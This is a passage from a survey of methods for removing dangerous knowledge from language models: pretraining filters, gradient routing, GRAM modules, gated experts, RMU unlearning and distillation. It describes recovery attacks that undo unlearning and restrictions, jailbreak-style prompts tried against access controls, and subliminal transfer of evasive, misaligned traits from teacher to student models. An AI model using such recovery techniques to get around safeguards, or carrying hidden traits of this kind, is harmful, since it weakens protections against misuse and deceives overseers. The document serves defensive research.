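To test how easily the models could recover medical knowledge, Rathi and Radford fine-tuned them on medical papers from the PubMed archive until each model predicted the papers as well as the unfiltered baseline. They compared filtering with RMU, an unlearning method that scrambles a trained model's internal activity on the subject it is meant to forget. At 1.8 billion parameters, the document-filtered model needed 1.5 times as many tokens as the RMU model to match the baseline, the loss-masked model 3 times as many, and the removal model 13 times as many. Before fine-tuning, the RMU model predicted medical text much worse than any of the filtered models, but most of that deficit disappeared within a few steps.

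Glarou and Jaggi ran a similar comparison for DETER and found a smaller advantage for token filtering. It took 2.2 times as much fine-tuning to undo as document filtering in their models with about a billion parameters, while Rathi and Radford's figures imply almost nine times for a somewhat larger model. Token filtering also raised the loss on medical questions 2.4 times as much as document filtering did, but it raised the loss on biology questions 2.3 times as much. On that measure, it removed more knowledge but was no more selective. Glarou and Jaggi pretrained only one model per setting, and their filters differed from the originals, so the true advantage of token filtering remains uncertain.

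The removal model in DETER caught up after only 230,000 tokens, perhaps a few dozen journal articles, whereas the *Deep Ignorance* models were still behind after 300 million. Much of this difference is probably due to measurement, since DETER measured loss on medical text and *Deep Ignorance* tested answers to questions about biological threats. A model that trains on medical papers quickly learns how such papers are written, which lowers its loss on other medical papers even if it has learned few facts. The unfiltered baseline did not have this practice. Answering questions about biological threats requires the facts themselves, so an attacker can catch up on loss more easily than on knowledge.

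### When the labels are wrong

The classifier disagrees with the autoencoder's labels on about 11% of tokens. To see how much such errors matter, Rathi and Radford randomly flipped some of the classifier's decisions and trained models of up to 521 million parameters on the resulting data. Small increases in the error rate made filtering much less effective, but once the rate was high, further increases mattered less.

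A developer with a poor classifier can compensate by removing anything that looks even slightly medical. This removes nearly all the medical text and much of the text on neighbouring subjects, so the model has to learn those subjects from what remains. Larger models do this better because they learn more from each example. In the experiments, aggressive filtering brought models closer to the ideal of knowing no medicine and plenty about everything else, but it also made them worse in every area.

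Token classifiers worked fairly well even with imperfect training labels. One trained on document-level labels, which mark every token in a medical document as medical, filtered only slightly worse than one trained on the autoencoder's labels, although the difference grew with model size. When the researchers trained a strong classifier on the output of a weak one, the strong classifier outperformed the weak one if it classified tokens but did worse if it classified whole documents.

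Random flips are a mild error because most of every topic is still labelled correctly. A classifier that consistently misses one branch of a subject would let the whole branch into training. Rathi and Radford also point out that their labels came from models far more capable than the ones they trained. A developer building the most capable model has no stronger model to do the labelling. The classifier also detects text about medicine, which is only a proxy for text that makes a model better at medicine, and some influential passages may not look medical.

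### Refusing what one does not know

Some researchers object that a model must understand a danger to recognise and refuse it. Research on offensive language provides evidence for this. Reducing the amount of toxic text in a model's training data makes the model produce less of it, but also makes it worse at identifying such text and harder to train to respond to it well. If dangerous biology works the same way, a filtered model might answer a request for help with a pathogen without recognising the danger. O'Brien and colleagues argue that a model without the relevant knowledge is unlikely to be of much help even if it never refuses, but this argument doesn't apply when the user supplies that knowledge in the prompt.

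Rathi and Radford tested the objection by training their 1.8-billion-parameter chat models to refuse common health questions and answer ordinary requests. On new questions, the removal model refused health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered baseline, with no notable increase in refusals of ordinary requests. The loss-masked model refused slightly fewer health questions than the baseline. The document-filtered model refused ordinary requests almost as often as health questions.

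The researchers think refusing is easy for the removal model because it only has to separate words it was trained on from words it wasn't. Toxic language is harder because insults mostly consist of words the model has seen elsewhere. In support of this, they found that small token-filtered models could distinguish medical text from other text about as well as the baseline could, but were much worse at distinguishing neurology from infectious disease.

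So the objection fails for a developer who wants a model to refuse a whole subject. It still holds if the model should discuss vaccines but refuse to discuss making a virus more transmissible, because a model trained on neither topic can't easily tell them apart.

### A widening gap can still close

The slowdown from filtering compares a filtered model with an unfiltered one trained on the same compute. It grows with model size, so filtering has its largest relative effect in the largest models, where it matters most. But both models get better as compute grows, so someone worried about misuse also needs to know whether the filtered model will ever reach a fixed level of ability.

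Suppose that the slowdown S grows with training compute C according to S = kC^g, where k and g are constants. The filtered model then predicts medical text as well as an unfiltered model trained with C/S, which is its effective compute:

C/S = C / (kC^g) = C^(1−g) / k

If g is below 1, the exponent 1 − g is positive, so effective compute keeps rising. The filtered model keeps learning medicine, even as it falls further behind an otherwise identical unfiltered model.

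The loss curves in Rathi and Radford's study suggest that g is below 1. For both kinds of model, loss falls as a power of compute, with exponent α for the unfiltered models and β for the filtered ones. Setting the two losses equal shows that effective compute grows as C^(β/α), so g = 1 − β/α. Rathi and Radford report that β is smaller than α on medical text, so g is above 0. As long as filtered models still improve at all with compute, β is above 0 and g is below 1.

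The paper gives numbers for the slowdown only at 1.8 billion parameters and shows the rest only in charts, so the following example assumes a value of g. For document filtering, 0.5 is a cautious choice. The 61-million-parameter models used about 1/890 of the largest models' compute, so a g of 0.5 would make their slowdown 30/√890, or about 1, meaning that the filter had no effect on them. A higher g would mean that the filter had helped them learn medicine.

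| Training compute (1.8-billion model = 1) | Parameters | Slowdown | Effective compute on medicine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8 billion | 30 | 0.03 |
| 100 | 18 billion | 300 | 0.33 |
| 900 | 54 billion | 900 | 1 |
| 10,000 | 180 billion | 3,000 | 3.3 |

With 900 times the compute, the filtered model predicts medical text as well as the original unfiltered model did, even though the slowdown has grown from 30 to 900. If compute rose tenfold every two years, that increase would take about six years. With a lower g, the filtered model would reach that level sooner.

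For token removal, the crossing may be too far off to matter. If the slowdown starts at 7,000 and g is again 0.5, the filtered model would need 49 million times the compute and about 13 trillion parameters. If g is 0.75, it would need more than 10^15 times the compute, which nobody will have. It is unclear from the published numbers which value of g is closer to the true one.

These figures are an illustration and extrapolate far beyond the data. The power law could fail in either direction. If the loss of filtered models levels off because they can learn no more about medicine from the remaining text, effective compute will stop rising and the gap will last. Rathi and Radford raise the opposite possibility, that sufficiently capable models could learn a dangerous skill from the few examples that get through the filter, or from a few more that a search tool supplies. They call for tests on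 models larger than 7 billion parameters and do not think filtering should be the only safeguard.

### What the rest of the training data supplies

A filtered model can keep improving in the forget domain partly because it learns something relevant from other subjects. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists as unresolved the question of when models can learn dangerous capabilities from innocuous data. In *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, Marosi and Antal (2026) measured the effect in harmless domains, including chess.

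Marosi and Antal trained chess models only on games in which nobody was ever in check, so the models never learned that a player must respond to a check. They then showed the models positions with a check. In 65–68% of games, the legal reply that the models ranked highest was the one the human had played, compared with 68–71% for models trained on all games. The models had learned from the rest of chess what a good move looks like. In a related experiment, a model read games with checks but, as in loss masking, received no training on the replies. It put about half of its probability on moves that ignored the check. When Marosi and Antal restored that training, the first million tokens, 0.9% of what a new model would need to learn the skill, moved a third of the probability away from such moves.

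Marosi and Antal describe the effect with one equation. Let f be the share of a skill's training examples that a developer keeps. At a given level of general progress, the odds that the model responds correctly are

odds(f) = f × odds(1) + (1 − f) × odds(0)

where odds(1) belongs to a model that had all the examples and odds(0) to one that had none. In chess, the model without examples had about 13% of the full model's odds early in training and only about 1.4% later on. The gap widened, just as it did in medicine. The equation matched the chess results closely without any adjustment, but it needed fitting for most of the other skills they tried.

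As the gap widened, closing it took fewer tokens relative to what a new model would have needed. Marosi and Antal trained models with 7 billion parameters on web text without training them to predict the names of capital cities, then restored that training at different points. At the last three points, one model needed 15%, 11% and 1.8% of the tokens that a new model would have needed, and a second needed 22%, 12% and 1.1%. Learning a scrambled list of capitals from the last point took 12 times as many tokens as learning the true one, so the models must already have known something about the real capitals. They had still read the names as context, which makes this a weaker intervention than removing them from the text.

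Document filtering gave a similar result. Marosi and Antal cut text about Rust, a programming language, to 3% of its normal share in the training data of another model of the same size. The model predicted Rust terms with 52% accuracy, compared with 76% for an unfiltered model. It made up half the difference after 9.4 million tokens of ordinary unfiltered text, 2.1% of what the unfiltered model had needed to reach the same accuracy. The 2.1% figure understates how much Rust text the filtered model needed, because the filter had let some through. Including that text, the filtered model had read 28% as much Rust as the unfiltered model had at the same accuracy.

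These results are compatible with *Deep Ignorance*, where filtered models resisted fine-tuning equal to 0.055% of their pretraining tokens, while the fine-tuning of Marosi and Antal's Rust model equaled up to 13%. But the results make it risky to assume that a filter that withstood a recovery test in one model will withstand it in a more capable one.

A low test score does little to predict this. Marosi and Antal compared pairs of models that all scored near the bottom on a withheld skill. The scores correctly predicted which model would relearn the skill more easily 53% of the time, barely better than chance. Accuracy rose to 85% when they instead used the performance of a model that had been trained on the withheld examples and was at the same level of general progress.

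## One model with removable modules

Each training run on filtered data produces a model with one set of capabilities. If a developer has four sensitive subjects and wants to give each customer only the ones they need, it could have to train sixteen models, one for each combination. Rathi and Radford suggest training one filtered model and adding the missing subject to copies of it. This avoids most of the training, but the developer still has to keep every copy running, including those that hardly anyone uses. Several groups have therefore tried to train a single model that keeps each subject in a separate part, which the provider can switch off for users who shouldn't have access to that subject.

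### Choosing where a model stores a subject

Each training step starts with a forward pass, in which the model predicts some text. A backward pass then works back through the network and calculates a gradient for every weight. The gradient measures how much the loss would change if that weight changed slightly, and it determines how training adjusts the weight. In *Gradient Routing* (2024), Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues proposed blocking some of these gradients depending on what the text is about. If virology papers can only change the weights in one region of the network, the model should store its virology knowledge there, and deleting that region should remove it.

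In the general form of the method, every connection in the network has a number α for each training example. The algorithm leaves the forward pass unchanged but multiplies the gradient flowing back through each connection by its α, so training is normal when α is 1 and the gradient stops when α is 0.

Cloud and colleagues first tried this on a small network that compresses pictures of handwritten digits into 32 numbers and then redraws them. They let pictures of 0 to 4 train only the first 16 numbers, and pictures of 5 to 9 only the last 16. A second network given only the last 16 numbers could redraw 5 to 9, but drew nearly the same blur for every digit from 0 to 4.

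Researchers routed a single word, "California", to one number in the internal activity of a language model with 303 million parameters. After training, that number was also closely linked to Oregon, Texas and Sacramento, which they had not routed. They call this absorption, meaning that once labelled examples have made part of a network specialise in a subject, related knowledge collects there too, even from unlabelled text. Absorption matters because a filter can remove only the documents it recognises, and the model learns from any it misses.

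Cloud and colleagues then used routing to remove a subject. They trained a 28-million-parameter model on children's stories and chose the stories that mention forests or trees as the forget domain. They added extra neurons, routed selected words from the tree stories to them, deleted the neurons after training, and repaired the damage with a little fine-tuning on the other stories. They report that when only some of the tree stories were labelled, this method beat every alternative they tried, including filtering.

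### Selective gradient masking

*Gradient Routing* blocks gradients partway through the backward pass, which also disturbs the gradients that reach the rest of the network. Text from the forget domain can still change some of the shared weights. *Beyond Data Filtering* (December 2025) presents a variant called selective gradient masking. It calculates all the gradients normally and discards the unwanted ones just before the weights change.

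Its main experiment removed biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on English Wikipedia. In each layer, the researchers reserved 64 of the 4,096 feed-forward units and one of the 32 attention heads (the parts that carry information from one word to another) for biology. When the model trained on a biology article, the whole network made the prediction, but only the reserved weights changed. For a tenth of the other articles, they temporarily set the reserved weights to zero so that the rest of the network learned to work without them. The whole network trained as usual on the remaining articles. After training, they removed biology by permanently setting the reserved weights to zero.

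They compared the result with two filters, one that removed biology articles and a stricter one that also removed articles on medicine, chemistry, and earth and environment. The table gives the results as compute ratios, where 1 means the model is as good as the unfiltered one.

| Method | Biology | Medicine, chemistry, environment | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology filtered | 0.05 | 0.93 | 1.10 |
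| Related subjects filtered too | 0.04 | 0.33 | 1.15 |
| Selective gradient masking | 0.01 | 0.62 | 0.95 |

Masking removed the most biology. It kept more of the neighbouring subjects than the strict filter did, but far less than the weaker filter. The masked model lost a little general knowledge, whereas the filtered models gained some because they were trained on more general articles in place of those removed. In the recovery test, the masked model needed 92 million tokens of biology to match the unfiltered model, the same as the strictly filtered model. A model treated with RMU, the unlearning method Rathi and Radford also tested, needed 13 million.

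A second recovery test started the masked model and the weakly filtered model from about the same level of general knowledge. The masked model's loss fell faster early in the test, and the researchers infer that masking had removed some of the biology knowledge only superficially.

For access control, the version with the reserved weights switched on also has to be good at biology, since the vetted biologists would use it. In the default design, its compute ratio on biology was only 0.15, because so few weights had learned the subject. When the researchers enlarged the reserved region and also let biology articles change some shared weights, the ratio rose to 0.70 with the region on and to 0.12 with it off. A provider using this method has to accept less complete removal to get a useful expert version.

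### How GRAM works

The language models in both studies had a single removable subject. GRAM, short for gradient-routed auxiliary modules, is the method that Roland and colleagues proposed in 2026 for removing several subjects independently. It keeps the ordinary feed-forward block in each layer as a core and adds a smaller block, or module, for each sensitive subject. The output of the layer is

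h_out = m₁E₁(h_in) + m₂E₂(h_in) + … + m_N E_N(h_in)

Here h_in is the list of numbers entering the layer, E₁ is the core, and E₂ to E_N are the modules. Each m is a switch set to 1 or 0, and m₁ is always 1. In the main experiment N is 5, and the four modules cover virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a programming language that stands in for a company's private code. A customer cleared only for virology gets E₁(h_in) + E₂(h_in) in every layer.

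The modules learn different subjects because the training program selects which of them take part in each batch. On a batch of ordinary web text, the core runs, and with probability p_cr (0.2 in the main experiment) one randomly chosen module runs too. The program then updates everything that ran, so a module sometimes trains on text outside its subject. If p_cr were 0, the core would never train on ordinary text with a module running. In tests on small models, that setting gave a compute ratio on general text of 0.98 with the modules off but 0.87 with one on. With p_cr between 0.4 and 0.8, both ratios were about 0.93. With p_cr at 1, the core depended on having a module, and its ratio without one fell to 0.79.

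When the batch consists of virology papers, the core and the virology module run, while the other three modules stay off and do not change. The training program always updates the virology module, but updates the core and the other shared weights only with probability p_as (0.5 in the main experiment). This setting controls how strictly GRAM separates the subjects. In the small models, raising p_as from 0 to 1 improved the ratio on general text from 0.90 to 0.97, but also raised the ratio on removed subjects from 0.69 to 0.89. A third setting, p_af, controls how often the model sees the sensitive subjects. Roland and colleagues showed the model Lisp at four times its share of the data, and the other three subjects at three times theirs.

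Each of the four modules can be turned on or off independently, so one training run gives 2⁴ = 16 profiles. Filtering would take 16 runs to produce them all. Roland and colleagues trained filtered models for only five of these profiles, so they report a fivefold saving.

The design does not guarantee that virology stays out of the core, because about half of the virology batches update the core. Experiments are needed to determine whether GRAM removes a subject as well as filtering does.

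### Comparing GRAM with filtering, adapters and unlearning

One alternative, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), adds pairs of small matrices, together called an adapter, to a finished model and trains only those. To use adapters for access control, a developer trains the main model without any of the sensitive subjects, freezes it, and trains one adapter for each subject. Another alternative, MaxEnt, is an unlearning method that trains a finished model to spread its predictions as evenly as possible on text from the forget domain.

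Roland and colleagues first compared the methods on 26-million-parameter models trained on two million computer-written children's stories, sorted into 48 topics. Four topics, including alien encounters, played the part of sensitive subjects. These are the average compute ratios:

| Method | Other stories | Topic kept | Topics removed | Removed topics after recovery test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
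| Filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| LoRA adapters | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| MaxEnt | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

GRAM's results were very close to those of filtering. The ratios for removed topics look high because a model trained without any text about aliens can still predict how children's stories usually go. One test story opens with a boy called Samuel hearing a strange whirring outside his house before dawn. The model had him meet a small glowing alien when the alien module was on, and see tiny robots working in the fields when it was off.

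The main experiment used 800-million-parameter models and real text. The core data was 16 billion tokens of educational web pages, code in languages other than Lisp, and general scientific papers. The papers were included so that a model without the virology module wouldn't score badly just because it hadn't been trained on text in that format. Each sensitive subject had about 40 million tokens, or 0.25% of the total.

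GRAM and the LoRA adapters performed about the same as the filtered models on general text, the subject kept and the subjects removed, and they resisted recovery about as well. MaxEnt initially lowered performance on the removed subjects, but fine-tuning on half a million tokens mostly restored it. Turning off a module mainly made the model worse at predicting specialist words. In a sentence about herpes, for example, it became worse at predicting "latency" and "viral" but not the grammar around them. Roland and colleagues chose these sentences as illustrations, so they may not be typical.

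If a provider needs only one subject at a time, adapters are a serious rival to GRAM, and a company that already has a filtered model could add them without redesigning its training. GRAM's virology score was the same whether virology was the only module on or all four were, while the LoRA model did worse in every category with all four adapters on. Roland and colleagues don't yet know why GRAM combines subjects better, even though it never trained with all its modules on. Their published comparison covers only one module and all four, so the ten profiles with two or three modules remain untested.

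A provider can also set a module's switch between 0 and 1. When Roland and colleagues gradually raised the setting, the model's performance in that subject rose smoothly to about the baseline's level, and its performance on general text didn't change. This could be useful for giving partial access, but it also means that anyone who steals the complete weights gets every subject. For open-weight models, they suggest deleting the sensitive modules before release.

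### When half the labels are missing

Every document in the experiments so far had a correct label. To test the methods with missing labels, Roland and colleagues removed the labels from half the training data and trained 400-million-parameter models on it. Filtering and LoRA treated unlabelled text as ordinary text, so their core models were trained on half of the virology data. GRAM ran and updated the core and all four modules on every unlabelled batch. The researchers had to make the core slightly smaller and the modules much smaller for this to work well.

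With all sensitive subjects turned off, the compute ratio on those subjects was 0.60 for GRAM and 0.85 for both alternatives. On general text, GRAM scored 0.96, compared with 0.99 for partly labelled filtering.

Roland and colleagues attribute the result to absorption. Labelled virology papers first make the virology module good at predicting virology. The module can then predict much of an unlabelled virology paper, so training on that paper mostly improves the module rather than the core. Deleting the module therefore removes much of what the model learned from unlabelled virology papers.

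*Beyond Data Filtering* provides some direct evidence for this. The researchers trained models on English and Spanish children's stories, with Spanish as the forget domain, then measured the gradients from stories with all masking turned off. Spanish stories produced much larger gradients, relative to the size of the weights, in the region reserved for Spanish than in the rest of the network. However, the shared weights responded almost as strongly to Spanish as to English, which fits the explanation less well. The researchers suspect that the direction of the gradients matters as well as their size.

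They also worked out how much Spanish got into the shared weights. In one run, 144 million tokens of Spanish had no label. After the researchers deleted the reserved region, the model predicted Spanish as well as an ordinary model that had read only 965,000 tokens of it, or 0.7% as much. The percentage fell as models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters. Filtering mistakes are most dangerous in large models, because large models learn more from each example. If the percentage keeps falling in much larger models, absorption would help most in those models.

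In the half-labelled test, filtering misses half of the forget-domain documents, whereas the keyword list in *Deep Ignorance* caught 98% of those in its test set. GRAM's advantage over a filter that good would presumably be much smaller. The Spanish experiment suggests that it would not vanish, since masking removed more of the model's Spanish than filtering did even when only 1% of the Spanish stories lacked labels. But the masked model's English was somewhat worse, about as good as the filtered model's after 80% of its training.

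### From 50 million to 5 billion parameters

Roland and colleagues repeated the comparison with seven model sizes, increasing the training data in proportion. They looked only at the profile that keeps virology and removes cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp. Larger filtered models fell further behind the baseline on the removed subjects but kept up with it on virology and general text. Rathi and Radford had found the same trend for medicine. GRAM and the LoRA adapters scored close to the filtered models at every size.

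Roland and colleagues suggest that a small model mostly learns general features of language, which it can pick up from any text, but that much of what a large model learns about nuclear physics has to come from texts on the subject.

The larger models also seemed harder to retrain, but this is partly because the test used about half a million tokens of recovery data per subject for every model size. That is about 22% of what the smallest baseline had read on each subject, but only 0.2% of what the largest had read. An attacker who had enough data to use the same 22% on a large model would do better than the chart shows.

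At 5 billion parameters, GRAM's virology score jumped above the trend. Roland and colleagues think a mistake in their training caused this. Training programs usually split a large batch into small pieces and add up the gradients. In the smaller GRAM runs, all the pieces in a batch activated and updated the same modules. This weakened what the modules learned, so the researchers showed the sensitive subjects more often to compensate. The 5-billion-parameter run could mix different kinds of text in one batch, which removed the problem, but they kept showing the sensitive subjects more often. In a check at 200 million parameters, changing the batching alone raised GRAM's ratio on subjects it was meant to keep from 0.75 to 1.11. The explanation is plausible, but they did not rerun the largest model to confirm it. A dotted line on the chart marks the value they would have expected.

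They trained each model of up to 800 million parameters three times, but the 2 billion and 5 billion parameter models only once, so chance could explain some of the differences at those two sizes. They also measured only loss, and don't know whether the separation lasts through the later training that turns a language model into a chat assistant. Cloud co-authored all three studies, so most of the evidence for gradient routing comes from one connected group of researchers.

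### Experts that owners or providers can withdraw

Two other designs build the removable part into a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer of such a model has several feed-forward blocks, called experts, and a small component called the router picks a few of them to process each token.

*FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) describes a model from the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit research organisation, that companies and other data owners can help train without handing over their data. Each owner makes a new expert by copying the feed-forward blocks of the same public model, then trains the copy on private data alongside the original blocks. The original blocks and the shared attention layers stay frozen. Because all the experts are trained to work with the same public model, they also work with one another. Experts trained without it became too different to combine.

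The router needs no joint training either. It compares each token with a list of numbers that represents an expert's kind of text, and each owner trains the list for their own expert. An owner can withdraw by deleting the expert and its list, without any retraining. With experts for seven kinds of text, including news, code and Reddit posts, the combined model improved on the public model by an average of 41% across 31 tests.

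FlexOlmo gives a stronger guarantee than GRAM about the data. An owner's texts change only that owner's expert and its list, never the shared weights, so withdrawing the expert removes everything the model learned from them. The guarantee doesn't extend to the subject of those texts, because a model without the mathematics expert still has whatever mathematics it learned from the public web text. Removing the data is enough for a publisher whose licence has run out, but not for a developer who wants a model with no knowledge of virology.

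Shi and colleagues also found that combining experts sometimes improved results on tests where no single expert had beaten the public model. This is useful in a collaboration, but it complicates access control, because a customer cleared for two harmless-looking modules might get an ability that neither provides alone. A provider with sixteen profiles may therefore have to test each one for dangerous capabilities.

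*Policy-Masked Private Experts* (Huang and Singh, 2026) focuses more on whether the switch works. The two independent researchers froze Qwen3-30B-A3B, an existing open-weight model, added 16 private experts to each of two layers, and trained the new experts to use software tools. The provider's account system, not the prompt, determines whether a user has permission to use them. In those two layers, the router chooses only among the private experts if the user has permission, and only among the public ones if the permission is missing or garbled.

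Huang and Singh tried 64 scenarios, including prompts that imitated privileged users and prompts that told the model to ignore its restrictions. The scenarios produced 96 requests that the system should have denied, and no private expert ran on any of them. An adapter with a similar on-off switch recorded 1,225 calls when it was supposed to be off, 0.04% as many as when it was on. This may be a flaw in that implementation, but it is a reason for providers to check that a disabled adapter has stopped running.

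The private experts affected the model's abilities less consistently. They raised the success rate from 56% to 61% on one test of tool use and from 51% to 72% on another. On a third, which the researchers had kept sealed until the end, the rate fell from 15.0% to 14.4%. Huang and Singh state that the public model may still have an ability when the private experts are blocked. Their design controls access to what the private experts add, so it suits a developer with new, sensitive training data better than one whose model has already learned too much.

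### Knowledge that does not come apart

The first limitation that Roland and colleagues list is that it may be impossible to remove a dangerous capability while keeping a useful one that overlaps heavily with it. This applies to any method, including filtering and every design with modules. In the Wikipedia experiment, for example, removing biology by masking left the model with a compute ratio of 0.62 in medicine, chemistry and environmental subjects, which the researchers wanted to keep.

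GRAM's results provide little evidence about this problem. Its sensitive subjects are far apart, and the general-text score averages over billions of tokens of web pages and code, so a model could lose a good deal of immunology without much effect on the score. GRAM also labeled documents by source. Research papers from certain categories of a paper archive counted as cybersecurity, while ordinary code and any educational web pages about viruses counted as core text. A low score on security papers therefore doesn't show that a model with the module off would be bad at hacking, since the core still has ordinary programming knowledge, as Kimi K3.1 Pro did.

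Narrower modules might help by letting a provider withhold a smaller part of virology. To test more modules, Roland and colleagues increased the number of removable topics in the children's stories from 4 to 20 while keeping their total share of the training text fixed. Scores on general text and kept topics stayed around 0.9. Removal became slightly weaker as each module had less text to learn from, with ratios on the removed topics between 0.65 and 0.74. But topics such as aliens and deadlines share little except the language, and none of these experiments tried to put what makes a virus spread more easily in one module while leaving what a vaccine maker needs to know in the core.

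## Taking knowledge out of a model that already has it

Filtering and GRAM have to start before a model has learned the subject. A strong model has usually already learned virology and hacking along with everything else, and training a second one from scratch is expensive. It would be cheaper to remove the subject from the existing model, or to use that model to train another that lacks it.

### How RMU works

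Li and colleagues published the method RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning) with the WMDP benchmark in 2024. Researchers still compare newer methods with RMU.

RMU acts on the hidden state, the list of numbers that a layer produces for each token. It picks one layer and one random direction, then trains the weights so that any text from the forget domain gives a hidden state close to the same point in that direction. The later layers then receive much the same input for a question about herpes as for one about anthrax, so the model can't answer either. On other text, RMU keeps the hidden states close to what they were. Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, write the loss as

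L = E_forget ‖h(t) − c·u‖² + α · E_retain ‖h(t) − h₀(t)‖²

Here h(t) is the hidden state for token t, h₀(t) is its value before unlearning, and u is the random direction. The constant c sets how far to push the hidden state along u, and α sets the weight on keeping hidden states unchanged for other subjects. Each E is an average over the tokens in that kind of text.

Unlearning can look very effective before the model is trained further. When Jin and colleagues applied RMU to Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, its WMDP-Bio score fell from 83.2% to 44.1% and its MMLU score stayed at 82.4%.

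### Why the knowledge comes back

The RMU loss controls the hidden state at one layer rather than the facts themselves, so weights elsewhere that hold facts about viruses can survive. Fine-tuning then only has to undo the misdirection, which is much easier than teaching the model virology. Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger raised this problem in their 2024 paper, *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) cites it among several studies in which fine-tuning quickly recovered supposedly lost knowledge.

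Later tests also found that fine-tuning can restore unlearned knowledge, even when the training data has nothing to do with the forget domain. Jin and colleagues trained their unlearned models on 250 million tokens of ordinary instructions and answers, leaving out the life sciences. The RMU version of Qwen3.5 went from 44.1% back up to 78.3% on WMDP-Bio. They also tried eight other unlearning methods. Gradient ascent reduced Qwen3.5 to chance on WMDP-Bio, but also to 28.1% on MMLU, which is hardly better than guessing. With NPO, the WMDP-Bio score barely changed under fine-tuning, from 76.4% to 76.0%, but NPO had removed very little knowledge.

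Imitating ignorance more closely might not fix these methods, because a model can behave almost exactly like one that never learned something and still have the knowledge in its weights. Lee and colleagues trained a 100-million-parameter model on a billion tokens each of English and Korean, and another of the same design on the English alone. Then they fine-tuned the bilingual model until its predictions matched the English-only model's almost exactly, on Korean text as well as English. When they trained both models on about 8 million tokens of Korean, the bilingual one regained the language much faster than the English-only one learned it. A third model, which started from random weights and learned to match the same predictions, was about as slow as the English-only one. The researchers found the same pattern in 300-million-parameter models that were supposed to add and subtract but not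 multiply or divide.

### Training a new model on the old one's outputs

The third model suggests a way around the problem. In distillation, a student model learns from the outputs of a teacher model instead of from text. Developers often use it to make a smaller, cheaper version of a large model. Lee and colleagues use it to train a student without the knowledge of the forget domain that remains in the teacher's weights.

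They first suppress the subject in the teacher with an ordinary unlearning method such as RMU or MaxEnt. This needs labels for less than 0.01% of the pretraining data. Next they create a student with random weights and run both models on the original pretraining text, Korean included. At each position the teacher gives every possible next token v a probability p_T(v), the student gives it p_S(v), and training reduces the mismatch

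KL = Σ p_T(v) · log(p_T(v) / p_S(v))

summed over all tokens in the vocabulary. On English, the student learns to predict well because the teacher does. On Korean, a teacher treated with MaxEnt spreads its probability almost evenly over the whole vocabulary, so the student learns to do that too. The developer therefore doesn't have to find every Korean document, as a filter would, although any Korean that the teacher still predicts well could get through.

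The students resisted relearning much better than their teachers, and in some cases almost as well as models trained on perfectly filtered data. The quality of the teacher mattered. In arithmetic, the RMU teacher scored 62% on addition and subtraction and 6.8% on multiplication and division, while the MaxEnt teacher scored 80% and 1.3%. The RMU teacher's student was less resistant than the MaxEnt teacher's. *DUET* (2026) reports a worse case, in which a student distilled from a teacher badly damaged by gradient ascent had poor general knowledge and still had not properly forgotten the subject.

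Starting from random weights means paying for another long training run. Lee and colleagues' cheaper version, UNDO, starts the student as a damaged copy of the teacher:

θ_student = (1 − α) · θ_teacher + α · β · N

Each θ is a full set of weights, and N is random noise of the kind used to initialize a new model. When α is 0, the student is an exact copy, and when α and β are both 1, it is a new random model. At α = 0.6 and β = 0.1, a setting the researchers used in several comparisons, each weight shrinks to 40% of its value and gains a little noise. Distillation then repairs the student until it reaches at least 95% of the teacher's performance on the retain domain or has gone through the pretraining data once.

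More damage makes the student more resistant, but the repair then takes more compute. Lee and colleagues measure resistance as the share of the gap between plain unlearning and perfect filtering that UNDO closes. If, after the same fine-tuning, an unlearned model got 80% of multiplication questions right, a filtered model 20% and an UNDO model 35%, UNDO would have closed 45 of the 60 points, or 0.75. For Korean, resistance rose roughly in line with α, and even α = 0.2 helped noticeably. For arithmetic, values below 0.55 helped little.

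At its strongest, UNDO matched perfect filtering with 60–80% of the compute of a filtered training run. This rightly leaves out the compute used to train the teacher, because a developer who wants both a restricted and a public version has already trained it. But the researchers count compute in training steps, which leaves out the predictions the teacher has to make at every step of distillation. Making predictions takes about a third as much compute as a full training step, so with a teacher of the same size the total would be closer to 80–107%. Most of the saving would then be in labelling.

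The test on dangerous knowledge gave less clear results. Lee and colleagues applied UNDO with α = 0.25 to Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with about 2 billion parameters, and tried seven ways of restoring its knowledge of WMDP topics. UNDO made both RMU and MaxEnt harder to reverse, but MMLU scores fell by 4.88% on average, and other methods offered a similar trade-off between resistance and general ability. The researchers attribute this to too little repair, since they distilled on only 0.015% as much text as Google used for pretraining. That is plausible, but nobody has yet shown that full-length repair of a large model removes the loss of general ability.

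### What else passes from teacher to student

A student can also pick up things that its training data doesn't seem to contain. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues reported this effect, which they call subliminal learning. They prompted a teacher to love owls, had it write lists of numbers such as "285, 574, 384", and removed anything that wasn't a number (Brodsky, *AI models are picking up hidden habits from each other*). A student trained on these lists came to prefer owls. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) gives figures for a similar experiment with cats. The original model chose cats in 3.1% of its answers. A student trained on an unbiased teacher's numbers chose them in 2.9%, and a student trained on a cat-loving teacher's numbers chose them in 91.1%.

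More worrying traits also passed from teacher to student. Cloud and colleagues fine-tuned teacher models to give evasive or incorrect answers, filtered visible signs of the trait out of the teachers' step-by-step solutions to maths problems, and trained student models on the rest. The students began to give misaligned answers to open-ended questions.

In these experiments, the transfer happened only when the teacher and student came from the same base model. Numbers written by GPT-4.1 nano affected another copy of GPT-4.1 nano but not Alibaba's Qwen2.5. The researchers' mathematical analysis explains why a common starting point helps. Whatever makes the teacher prefer owls also slightly changes which numbers it writes. A student that starts from the same weights can match those numbers by shifting its weights in the same direction, which also moves it toward preferring owls. A student that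 starts from different weights has to change them in a different way to match the numbers.

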